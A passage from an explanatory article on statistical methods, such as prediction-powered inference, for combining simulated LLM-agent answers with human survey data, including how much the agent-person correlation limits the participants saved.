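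Simulating more people shrinks the first term almost to nothing but doesn't change the second. The estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. When $N$ is very large, the corrected estimate has a lower variance than that only if the covariance is more than half of $\sigma_f^2$.

At the party, five of the ten guests joined the conversation (option B), and so did eight of their agents. Suppose the host simulates 1,000 more guests and 80% of those agents choose B. Among the original ten, the guests' rate is 30 points below their agents', so the corrected estimate is $80\% - 30\% = 50\%$. This removes the agents' bias, but the ten guests' answers alone already gave an estimate of 50%.

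The agents add no precision either. Both guest and agent chose B in four cases out of ten, which is exactly what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) = 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0$$

With variances of 0.25 for the guests and 0.16 for the agents, the host's corrected estimate, which uses 1,000 simulated people, has a standard error of about 20 points. An estimate from the ten guests alone is more certain, with a standard error of 16 points.

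Researchers can avoid this loss by giving the agents less weight. *Prediction-powered inference*, the method that Hullman and colleagues discuss most fully, starts from the human average and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the agents. The best value depends on the covariance, and at the party it is 0. With the best weight and a very large number of agents, the variance is

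$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and their agents' answers to that question. The share of participants that a researcher can save is therefore $\rho^2$.

| Correlation between person and agent | Participants saved |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 81% |

Ahn and colleagues measured this same quantity as the share of individual differences that agents explain. It was 4.4% for the digital twins in the 19 new studies, so those twins could replace roughly 44 of 1,000 participants. An agent that only predicts the common answer can't replace any participants, however high its match rate, because the human sample already shows that answer.

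Published gains from adding simulated answers to human ones have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 people would have. For a simple average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. In two large social surveys with 100 human answers, the gain was at most 14%.

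The method is most worthwhile when each human answer is expensive, the study needs many of them, and the agents can predict how individuals' answers to the question differ. A health agency that needs 10,000 patients could recruit 1,200 fewer if predicted and actual answers had a correlation of 0.35. A panel company that already holds long interviews with thousands of members is also well placed, because it can ask a few hundred of them a new question and simulate the rest. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers choose a method and divide a budget between people and predictions.

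In a small study, using agents rarely saves enough participants to justify building and running them. With 100 participants and a correlation of 0.20, it saves four. A small sample also gives a poor estimate of the correlation. In the party example, the estimate was zero, but with ten guests the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6, so the host couldn't choose a sensible weight. And a researcher who collects enough human answers to measure the agents' errors well may already be able to answer the question from those alone.

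The human sample must also represent the people the agents stand for. If only students answer, the correction removes the agents' errors about students but may leave or worsen their errors about pensioners. Correcting the overall average doesn't correct the average for each subgroup, so separate figures for younger and older customers need separate corrections.

A correction also doesn't carry over from one question to the next. The 30 points that the host subtracts apply only to joining the conversation at this party, and agents that overstate B here might understate it at an office dinner. So the city has to ask some riders about the night bus itself.
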